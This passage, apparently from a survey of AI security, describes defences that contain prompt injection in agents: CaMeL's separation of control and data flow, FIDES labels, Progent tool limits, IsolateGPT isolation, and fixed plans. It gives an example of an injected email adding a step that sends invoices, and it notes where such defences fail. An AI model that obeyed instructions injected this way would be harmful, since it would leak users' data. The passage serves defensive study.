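Other designs limit what can happen if the network is fooled. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, describes several. CaMeL separates control flow, which determines what the system does, from data flow. FIDES attaches security labels to data as it moves through an agent and enforces rules based on those labels. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions separately from one another.

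Suppose the software fixes the plan "open the email, summarise it, show the summary" before the model receives the email. Then nothing in the email can add a step that sends the March invoices, whatever the network computes, so this protection, like the voting defence against poisoning, does not depend on the network's architecture. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injections in job applications, describes such designs as aiming to contain the consequences of an injection, since they do not prevent the injection itself. For example, the email might still make the summary false.

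The loss of usefulness depends on how much the task relies on outside text. A fixed plan works for a summary, but an agent asked to install a program may need to follow the instructions that come with it, and it can't know all the steps before reading them. The software then has to block the task, ask the user to approve each step, or let the outside text direct some of the agent's actions. With the last option, an attacker who can alter the instructions can again influence what the agent does. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for attention gates, which can enforce a boundary between trusted and untrusted text but can't determine where it should be.
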